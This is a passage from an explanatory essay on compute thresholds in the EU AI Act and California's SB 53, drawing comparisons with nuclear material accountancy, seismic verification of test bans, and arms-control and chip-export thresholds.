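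Anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only their own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

A modifier may not know *O*, because AI companies usually keep it secret. If it can't reasonably estimate *O* either, its limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, whether a modifier counts as a provider can therefore depend on whether the original developer published its figure. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 5 × 10^24. The second company is not a provider if *O* is public, because the limit is then 10^25, but it becomes one if *O* is secret and it can't estimate the figure, because the lower limit applies.

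California considered a fixed number in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model. That is 30% of the compute for an original model of 10^26 operations, close to the European fraction, but only 3% for one of 10^27. SB 53 has neither a fixed number nor a fraction for fine-tuning.

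Both sets of rules can also leave no one responsible for a modified model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the first company never trained a model above the threshold, and the second added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the one-third test is only indicative.

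The same problem arises in California, with numbers ten times larger. The modified model might count as a frontier model, but the statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the "person has used, or intends to use", and neither company would have used enough.

### One invented model under both laws

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, with 100 billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. A larger model from the same company, the teacher, generated private training text for Heron, and the company kept a fifth of it. An earlier attempt at pre-training failed, and the company threw away the weights. After its release, Heron processes a trillion tokens a day for users, using roughly 2 operations per parameter per token.

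The table gives operations in units of 10^24, so the European threshold appears as 10 and the Californian one as 100. "Open" means the rules do not clearly settle the matter.

| Activity | Operations (10^24) | Europe | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | In | In |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.8 | In | In |
| Writing synthetic text that the company kept | 0.4 | In | Open |
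| Writing synthetic text that it discarded | 1.6 | In | Open |
| Abandoned first run | 1.5 | Open, probably out | Open |
| Training the teacher | 30 | Out | Open |
| Training a reward model | 0.1 | Out | Open |
| Evaluations | 0.2 | Out | Out |
| Answering users for a year | 73 | Out | Out |

In Europe, the activities that clearly count add up to 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so Heron is above the threshold. It would have been below if the rule had counted only pre-training, or if it had ignored discarded text, which would have given a total of 9.4 × 10^24. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a company this close to the threshold would also have to measure carefully.

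Under California's rules, the activities that clearly count total 9.0. If every open item also counted, the total would be 42.6, still less than half the threshold. Heron is therefore not a frontier model under those rules, however the open items are resolved.

If every figure were ten times larger, the clear total in California would rise to 90, just under the threshold, and the highest possible total to 426. Counting any one of the discarded text, the abandoned run or the teacher's training would push Heron over the threshold. The company would already be a frontier developer because of the teacher, which would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, but it couldn't tell from the statute whether it owed a transparency report for Heron.

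The largest entry in the table is the computation that the original Heron uses to answer its users in its first year. No jurisdiction counts this computation, although it is more than six times the amount that Europe counts for the model's training.

### The rule as a program

The Heron calculation can be written as a short check. The arrows mark inputs that a person must rule on before the program can use them.

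```
INPUTS
  T       threshold: 10^25 in Europe, 10^26 in California
  rows    all activities behind this model   <- "same model"
  ops     operations for each row,
          performed or planned               <- "intends to use"
  status  IN, OUT or OPEN for each row       <- "material modification",

"contributes to capabilities"

SUM
  low  = total ops of all IN rows
  high = low + total ops of all OPEN rows

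COMPARISON AND OUTPUT
  if low > T          ->  ABOVE
  else if high <= T   ->  BELOW
  else                ->  UNSETTLED, with a list of the OPEN rows
```

For Heron, the program would return ABOVE in Europe and BELOW in California. For the version ten times larger, it would return UNSETTLED in California. The same program can run the one-third test if *T* is a third of the original model's training compute and the rows cover only the modification.

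The definition of "same model" determines which rows belong in the list. The European Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of that model, even after release. Under this reading, the total can only rise, and a company has to track it for as long as it develops the model. This is hard to reconcile with the preamble, which counts improvements made "prior to deployment".

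The Commission also has not explained how to count two variants of one base model. If the base took 8 × 10^24 operations, and the company then used another 1.5 × 10^24 on each of two versions, one for programmers and one for conversation, it has either one model at 1.1 × 10^25 or two at 9.5 × 10^24 each. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate families of models, or developers, to avoid this question. California leaves part of it to large frontier developers, which must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

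A ruling on "material modification" settles the status of changes other than fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, such as merging weights. It is unclear whether "material" refers to the modification's effect on the model or to the computation it took. Merging takes almost no computation, but it can bring in a lot of earlier training. In Europe, the corresponding question is whether an activity contributed to the model's capabilities.

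The phrase "intends to use" extends the count to operations that nobody has performed yet. A program can read a company's chip reservation, but the company may reserve enough for 1.2 × 10^26 operations and plan to stop at 9 × 10^25 if the results are good. The Commission expects a company to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins.

California's wording is more awkward. A company can become a frontier developer by starting a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that many operations. Read literally, the statute regulates the company before it regulates the model. Incident reports concern frontier models, so the duty to report might not begin until the run passes the threshold.

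### What to do while a question is open

An automatic monitor should first check whether the open question could change the result. If every ruling an official might make gives the same result, ABOVE or BELOW, the monitor can record the question and continue. If the dispute is about which rows belong to the model, it can run the check on each possible list of rows and compare the results. If the dispute is about intention, it can do the same with the highest and lowest plausible plans.

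If the answers differ, the monitor should return UNSETTLED and send the open rows to a named official with a deadline, rather than pick an answer itself. In the meantime, the company should meet the duties that cost little and are easy to undo, such as notifying the regulator, keeping records and reporting incidents. Fines and orders to stop training should wait until the official rules.

The EU's procedure for contested classifications is a partial precedent. A company that disputes the presumption of high-impact capabilities must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

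That procedure applies to models known to be above the threshold, so using it for a model whose total is in doubt would extend it. The argument for this is that the company has the records and can best resolve the doubt. If unresolved totals counted as BELOW by default, a company would benefit from keeping its accounts vague. The argument against is that a company might spend months under duties no legislature meant to impose, while an official with no reason to hurry considers the case. The deadline is meant to prevent this, and the official's ruling should then apply to every later case with the same facts, so that companies do not have to ask again.

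California could not do this without changing its law, because SB 53 has no provisional status. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million. No company should be penalized because a program guessed what "material" means. For now, California could only question the developer about an UNSETTLED result.

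The state can reduce the number of open questions through the Department of Technology's annual review of the definitions. In that review, the department must consider whether companies can work out their status before training begins, how complicated this is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A definition that settled the open rows in the Heron table would help with all three.

Regulators would also need to see the individual entries behind a company's total. In Europe, a company that notifies the Commission has to give its total computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it made the estimate. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that lists each activity, the computation it took and the reason for leaving anything out. With only the total, an official could confirm that it exceeds the 10^25 threshold but could not recalculate it.

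## Measuring against the threshold

Every measurement has some error, which rarely matters when it is small. But when the error is larger than the threshold, inspectors can follow every rule and still be unable to tell a breach from measurement error. The IAEA has had this problem for decades at large plants that handle plutonium.

Checking a store of cans is comparatively simple because each can is either full or empty. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, which then moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid and often leaves as a powder. About once a year, the operator cleans out the equipment, measures what is there and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

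MUF = opening stock + plutonium received − plutonium sent out − closing stock.

With perfect measurements and no losses, the MUF would be zero. In practice it never is, so inspectors have to decide how large a figure should worry them.

### Why 8 kg is too small to see

Johnson (2009), in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, calculated the size of the problem at Japan's Rokkasho plant, where she had led the IAEA's safeguards project. The plant was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would contain about 8,000 kg of plutonium. A 1% uncertainty in its accounts is therefore 80 kg, or ten significant quantities (SQs).

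Suppose this 80 kg is the standard error, so that an honest plant's MUF falls within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm must set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. If the true loss is exactly 132 kg, measurement error is as likely to hide it as to exaggerate it, so the alarm goes off only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably find is therefore

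*E* = 3.29 × *u* × *A*,

where *u* is the relative uncertainty and *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. For 8,000 kg and 1%, *E* is about 263 kg, or 33 SQs.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published this argument in 1990, and Lyman returned to it in 2005. Miller's own figure for Rokkasho was 246 kg, which implies he assumed a slightly smaller throughput of about 7,500 kg. The next table gives the chance of an alarm for different losses, assuming normally distributed errors.

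| Plutonium actually missing | Chance that the alarm goes off |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (1 SQ) | 6% |
| 80 kg (10 SQs) | 26% |
| 132 kg (16 SQs) | 50% |
| 263 kg (33 SQs) | 95% |

A state that took one bomb's worth of plutonium over a year would raise the chance of an alarm by about one percentage point, so the accounts alone would hardly deter it.

Inspectors could set the alarm lower, but an alarm with a 95% chance of catching an 8 kg loss would also go off in 94% of the years when nothing was missing. Lyman argued in 2005 that the IAEA should tolerate more false alarms, since people had accepted stricter airport screening after the September 11 attacks. But in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014), Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman warned that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the detectors.

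The other remedy is to measure better. To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably, the plant would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput. According to Lyman, the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing plants was 1% in 1990 and still 1% in 2001. Johnson said in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7–0.8% would leave Rokkasho far from the goal of one SQ. At that uncertainty, the smallest reliably detectable loss under the formula would still be 184–211 kg.

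The same 1% error would be good enough at a small plant. If only 240 kg of plutonium passed through in a year, the standard error would be 2.4 kg and inspectors could meet the goal. The goal is harder to meet at a larger plant because the measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium processed, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

Plants also measure plutonium better at some stages than at others. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* gives the percentages in the second column below, and the third column applies them to a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year.

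| Where the plutonium is | Uncertainty | Equivalent in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Used fuel, as calculated by the reactor operator | 3–10% | 240–800 kg |
| Dissolved fuel in the plant's input tank | 0.3–1.0% | 24–80 kg |
| Purified plutonium solution | 0.2–0.8% | 16–64 kg |
| Waste, with at most 0.5% of the plutonium | 5–25% | 2–10 kg |

The first good measurement comes only after the operator has chopped up and dissolved the fuel. Even with the best figure for the tank, the solution and the waste, the errors combine to about 29 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss only if it were at least about 95 kg, or 12 SQs.

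This calculation assumes that each instrument is wrong in the same direction all year. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel out. For 400 batches of 20 kg, each with an independent error of 1%, or 0.2 kg, the error in the total is 0.2 kg times the square root of 400, or 4 kg. But if the tank's calibration is 1% too high, every batch is wrong by the same 0.2 kg and the total is wrong by 80 kg. Repeating the measurement doesn't reduce this error, because the same calibration affects every reading.

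For a while the IAEA used an "accountancy verification goal" based on *E*, in effect asking inspectors to look for losses that their instruments had a realistic chance of detecting. The term had disappeared from its inspection criteria by 1991. Some saw the change as a return to a stricter standard, but Lyman suspected that it also hid how poor the measurements were. The goal of one SQ remained, although no one could meet it at large plants by accounting alone.

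### Discrepancies at real plants

Several plants have reported discrepancies of more than one SQ. None of the cases below involves proof that somebody took plutonium.

The 69 kg discrepancy in Japan arose at the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, which made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed powder collecting inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. PNC and experts from the Los Alamos laboratory built a detector to measure this "holdup" without opening the boxes, but its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg on 69 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was dust in the gloveboxes, the IAEA couldn't rule out that somebody had taken 8 kg.

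The IAEA asked PNC to cut the boxes open and remove the powder. PNC refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public in 1994. The company then closed the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones. It announced in 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still have been more than one SQ.

The Tokai site also had 100–150 kg of plutonium in scrap from decades of fuel research. Moisture and other impurities interfered with the measurements, leaving an uncertainty of 10–50%, when the IAEA considered 4% acceptable. At 10%, the standard error on 150 kg is 15 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 49 kg or more. The IAEA wanted PNC to purify the scrap chemically so that a small sample would represent the rest. In 1998 it announced a five-year programme to do this, but Lyman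 could find no public account of the result.

The problem at Tokai's reprocessing plant was the estimate of how much plutonium had come in. Japan said in January 2003 that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than reactor operators had calculated was in the fuel, a shortfall of nearly 3%. A few months later, officials attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium. Lyman wondered how they could be so precise about plutonium in waste, where it is hardest to measure. The remaining 59 kg, or about seven SQs, is a little under 1% of all the plutonium the plant had handled, so either a measurement error of the expected size or a theft could explain it.

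In France, Euratom reported an "unacceptable" MUF at the Cadarache fuel plant in 2002. It took about two years to accept the operator's explanation, which involved differences between the inspectors' and the operator's measurements, and poorly defined old material. After the plant closed, the operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes, but by October 2009 workers had collected 22 kg and expected the total to reach as much as 39 kg. The accounts could therefore have been wrong by almost four SQs without anyone noticing.

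An audit of the British site at Sellafield, published in February 2005, reported a MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), correctly said that this did not mean anyone had removed material. But a MUF of zero would not have proved that no one had, because a measurement error of 30 kg could offset a theft of 30 kg and make the books balance.

Kuperman and colleagues also cite, as suspected diversion, a 19.8 kg discrepancy that inspectors found at an Iranian laboratory in 2011 and that Iran had only partly explained by early 2013. The material was natural uranium, for which one SQ is 10 tonnes, so the discrepancy was about one five-hundredth of an SQ. That is poor evidence that enough material for a bomb had gone missing. The discrepancy came from conversion experiments between 1995 and 2002, and was worth pursuing as a clue to what Iran had done in them.

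### Seals, cameras and faster accounts

The IAEA also relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors can seal tanks of plutonium solution so that nobody can draw any off without leaving a trace. Cameras can film the pool where used fuel arrives and the machinery that carries it to be chopped up. These measures work best against an operator who tries to send undeclared fuel around the measuring points. They are less effective against one who removes a little plutonium at a time from the middle of the process, because a plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to seal or film them all.

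At Rokkasho, instruments also track the level of solution in each tank and its movement between tanks. If the level in one tank falls and the level in the next doesn't rise, inspectors can investigate that specific event, even when the loss is too small to stand out in the yearly total. Johnson wanted to add random, short-notice inspections, but Kuperman and colleagues reported in 2014 that these had not yet begun.

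All this is expensive. In 2008, Rokkasho and the Tokai reprocessing plant took up 20% of the IAEA's inspection effort, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*. To save money, the IAEA also agreed to share Rokkasho's laboratory with the operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering. The team that designed the system said its success depended most on "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator. That is worrying because inspectors would need the system most in a country that didn't cooperate.

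Near-real-time accounting reduces the statistical error by balancing the books more often. If the operator does this every week, only about 154 kg of plutonium passes through between balances. With a measurement error of 1%, the standard error is 1.5 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 5 kg. Miller concluded that weekly inventories could detect the sudden loss of one SQ.

More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Inspectors can set a higher alarm level to bring the yearly chance back to 5%, but the smallest loss they can reliably find then rises to about 7.3 kg, barely within the goal.

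A full inventory takes about a week, including the cleaning, so a plant can't do one every week and still operate. For weekly accounts, the operator has to measure the plutonium while it is still in the equipment, which is less accurate. One system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%. If the equipment held 100 kg, that alone would give a standard error of 6 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 20 kg or more. Weekly accounts are also poor at detecting slow theft. A state that takes 8 kg over a year needs to remove only about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error in the best case.

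The leak at Thorp, another plant at Sellafield, was an unplanned test of this method. In 2001, BNFL and Euratom officials had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" there. After the leak had gone unnoticed for eight months, BNFL explained that its accounting system was not designed to follow material so closely. Lyman called the earlier claim a bluff. Still, with several safety indicators faulty, the plant's accountants were the first to notice a problem. In March 2005 they found a gap between the plutonium expected in the fuel and the amount measured. Staff needed another month to find the leak.

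### How geology inflated Soviet bomb tests

An error that affected every measurement in the same way led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty limited each underground test to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. American analysts could not visit the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

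They used the body-wave magnitude *m*, a measure of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior. It rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y*. For explosions in hard rock at the US test site in Nevada, a standard formula is

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*,

so a test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 5.7. But the upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold and stable rock that transmits the waves much better. Seismologists later fitted a separate formula for it:

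*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

Here the same 150 kilotons gives a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would estimate the yield of this legal test at about 465 kilotons, three times the limit.

American officials corrected for the difference between the sites, but for years their correction was too small. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, though it called the evidence ambiguous. Many seismologists outside the government disagreed. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. Two years later the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

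The estimates also had random error. Analysts commonly put the uncertainty of a single estimate at a factor of two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could easily look like anything from 75 to 300, and half of the estimates for tests right at the limit would exceed it. Averaging 20 such estimates reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.17. But averaging doesn't correct a formula that is wrong for the geology, so more data would have made the analysts more confident in an answer that was three times too high.

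The treaty's 1974 protocol already contained a remedy. It required the two sides to exchange information about the rock at their test sites and the yields of a few past explosions, which would have let each calibrate its formula. But the exchange was to happen only after ratification, and American doubts about verification helped delay ratification until 1990.

In August and September 1988, the two countries each measured one explosion at the other's test site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb and the spreading shock wave crushes it. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave and so the yield. This method doesn't rely on a seismic signal that has travelled a long way through the Earth, but it requires foreign technicians at a nuclear test site before the explosion.

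A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements for planned tests above 50 kilotons and to inspect the rock at the sites of those above 35. It also allowed some seismic recording inside the other country. The treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never used the new rights on a Soviet explosion.

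The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the ceiling a year would not count as violations, because even a bomb's designers can't predict its yield exactly. An estimate of 465 kilotons was too far above the ceiling to qualify for this allowance.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

An AI developer can estimate its training compute from the model or from the hardware. The estimate from the model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. It does roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to calculate how the parameter should change.

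The second method is

chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

A hypothetical model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. The first method gives 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. According to the company's records, training used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 20 days. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, the second method gives 1.09 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

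Neither estimate is necessarily a mistake. Chips may have repeated some calculations to save memory or after a crash, and the counting rules determine whether those repeats belong in the total. Or the utilisation may have been 35%, and then the second method also gives about 9.6 × 10^24. The two estimates are within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

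Outsiders can also make mistakes with either method. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, an analyst who multiplies by the full trillion will overestimate the compute by a factor of 20. Even without this mistake, errors multiply, so an analyst who knows both the parameters and the tokens only to within a factor of two will have a highest estimate sixteen times the lowest.

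### How far outsiders disagree

Published estimates differ by more than that. The Brookings Institution's *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model met California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and that the threshold was "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, which would put the largest models at 10^24 operations or fewer. But outside analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment in October 2025 thought that a few models had already passed 10^26, and European officials had treated GPT-4 as above 10^25 in 2023. Brookings is probably wrong, but a gap of at least a hundredfold between published accounts is far too large for anyone to enforce a threshold using outside estimates alone.

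More recent figures are closer but still differ by a factor of about three. Sacks put the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10^27 operations, while Nesov's guess for the first version of Anthropic's Fable 5 was 3 × 10^26. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in compute, because Sacks and Nesov were describing different models.

Counting chips from outside is also hard. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian report on an investigation by the Guardian, says internal Microsoft documents showed 2.2 million AI chips in operation. Experts had forecast twice as many. An analyst who put the forecast into the hardware formula would have doubled the result before making assumptions about utilisation or time.

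Regulators have not yet done much to settle such disagreements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the UK, and found that all three relied on figures that companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check them. Ansari also assessed how soon several methods could be ready:

- Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But each company sees only its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre has no outside supplier to ask.
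- Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In cooperative tests it was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.
- Electricity meters can reveal a large group of chips. They can't by themselves distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.
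- Counters on the chips could record the operations directly. The H100 already has some, but its makers designed them for finding faults, and software can interfere with them. Secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely.

The 95% figure has the same weakness as the alarms at a reprocessing plant. Suppose 10 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag nine or ten training runs and about 500 harmless jobs. That is useful if somebody has time to check about 510 jobs, but a flag on its own would be very weak evidence against a customer.

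The methods that would matter most for a treaty between rivals are the least mature. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reaches a similar view in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking what the chips are doing are not ready.

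### Auditing all of a company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed an audit that resembles nuclear material accountancy. An AI company would account for everything its chips did, instead of estimating the size of one training run. The proposal aims to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, so the audit measures shares of chip time rather than total operations.

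The company would first log every job on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and who ran the job. Entries for research jobs would include the code and data. Entries for running a model would record which model was used and, for customer work, whether the results were used in training. Entries would link to each other so that an auditor who found an AI agent starting new research jobs could trace the chain of jobs.

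The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the jobs into categories. AI systems would do some of the sorting, and people would do the rest. Any work that made models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made them safer. Idle chips would get their own category, since otherwise a company could explain away a great deal of compute as unused.

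In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for checking for misuse and 4% for other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, so it counts toward capabilities and brings that total to 66%.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies might publish these figures every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. Readers could then judge whether the company had labelled its projects honestly. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish where false statements are punished, starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and moving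 later to financial disclosures, where executives face real liability.

A third-party auditor would check the result. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this work into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is being used as the company claims, and that the company has no hidden compute. Nuclear inspectors likewise have to verify declared material and detect secret plants, and in Iraq they managed only the first. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs both checks. For instance, if a company must wait before using a new model in its own research, someone has to check that the model isn't already running on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

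Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. The 6% is an estimate for a system nobody has built, whereas the IAEA's 1% reflects long experience with real plants. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and were "not very confident" in any particular detail.

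How much a 6% error matters depends on what the auditor is checking. The paper discusses a cap of 15% on capabilities research. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, 40% more than the cap allows. That is a serious breach, but an auditor could still easily tell that company from one that used 66%.

The same 6% error would be far too large for enforcing a limit on single training runs. Suppose a company has a million chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second all year. Together they perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations, so a 6% error is about 7.6 × 10^26. The company could fit a training run of more than seven times California's threshold, or 76 runs of 10^25 operations, within that margin. The auditor would need an error below 0.08% to reduce the margin to a single run of 10^25 operations.

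## How parties adapt to a threshold

Governments and companies care which side of a threshold they are on, and they often know where it is before they design the ship, missile, chip or model it covers. Some stop just short of it. Others exploit the definition, redesign the feature officials measure, or move their effort to something officials don't count. Much of this is legal. Whether it defeats the rule's purpose depends on how much the danger falls along with the measured quantity.

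### Missiles that fly 280 kilometres

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, is an informal agreement among governments to restrict exports of missiles and the technology to make them. Its strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports, so a manufacturer that wants foreign customers has a strong reason to stay below those figures.

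Russia's army can fire its Iskander ballistic missile 400–500 km. *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the export version a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just below both MTCR limits. When Russia's state arms exporter was offering the missile to foreign buyers, the Azerbaijani news agency Trend gave the payload as 400 kg and linked it to the MTCR.

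The basic air-launched version of BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had a range of 290 km. After India joined the MTCR in June 2016, the developers extended the range. The defence publisher Janes estimates that the newer version can fly 450–500 km. Ordinary engineering progress may explain some of the increase, but the timing suggests that the export rules had held the range down.

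The threshold did make the exported missiles less dangerous. The area a missile can reach grows with the square of its range, so a buyer with a 280 km Iskander can threaten about half the area it could with a 400 km version. But people 250 km from the launcher are no safer. The limits are also not binding. An Arms Control Association table lists the 280 km version in Armenia and the 400 km version in Belarus, a close Russian ally.

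### Ten thousand tons, not counting fuel

After the First World War, the main naval powers wanted to stop an expensive race to build bigger warships. In the Washington Naval Treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), they set limits for each type of ship. Cruisers, which are smaller than battleships, could displace at most 10,000 tons and carry guns of at most 8 inches in calibre.

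The negotiators then had to decide what to include in a ship's weight. American delegates objected to counting fuel, because their ships had to cross the Pacific and would need more of it than, say, Italian ships in the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, a 10,000-ton American cruiser would have less weight left for guns and armour. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the compromise was "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores on board but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers.

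This was a reasonable counting rule, but every ship at sea weighed more than its treaty displacement. The first American cruisers built under the treaty, the Pensacola class, complied with a standard displacement of 9,100 tons, though they weighed about 11,500 tons fully loaded. Italy's Zara class clearly breached the ceiling, displacing at least 11,300 tons even without fuel.

The treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier had a larger gap. It covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller carrier did not count against a country's total carrier tonnage. Japan began to build one, the Ryūjō. When the powers met in London in 1930, they changed the definition to include any carrier "whatever its displacement". The text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

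The London treaty also divided cruisers by their guns. Japan could have twelve cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, and it already had that many built or under construction. It had a separate allowance of 100,450 tons for cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Under this allowance it designed the Mogami class, four large ships with fifteen guns each of exactly 6.1 inches.

The designers planned from the start for the navy to be able to replace these guns with 8-inch ones. Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty system, the limits expired at the end of 1936, and from 1939 the navy fitted each ship with ten 8-inch guns. The ships' guns had stayed within the limit for as long as it applied. But because the treaty classified ships by the guns they carried, it did not protect the other powers against ships designed to take larger ones later.

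Japan also lied about the ships' weight, declaring 8,500 tons each when the design figure was 9,500. This hid 4,000 tons across the class. When British naval intelligence passed on the declared figure in 1935, the head of British warship design said that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. The attempt to fit so much into so little weight left the ships top-heavy, with welds that cracked during gunnery trials. The navy had to widen the hulls, which made the ships heavier and slower.

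So under the same treaties, parties used a definition honestly, designed ships in anticipation of the rule's end, and made false declarations. An inspector with a good way to weigh ships could have caught the false declarations, but could have done nothing about the convertible turrets.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds, one for how much arithmetic it could do and another, set at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. According to Fortune (2023), officials targeted chips with fast connections because customers can link many of them together in a data centre.

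Nvidia's A100 chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s. The company soon made a version for China, the A800, which ran at 400 GB/s but could do just as much arithmetic. Euronews (2022) reported that Nvidia told Reuters the A800 met the U.S. government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to go faster. Nvidia later made the H800, a similar version of its next chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers were able to work around the slower connections.

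BIS changed the tests a year later. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the agency announced that it was dropping connection speed and adding "performance density" to "preempt future workarounds". The rule now uses two quantities:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in mm².

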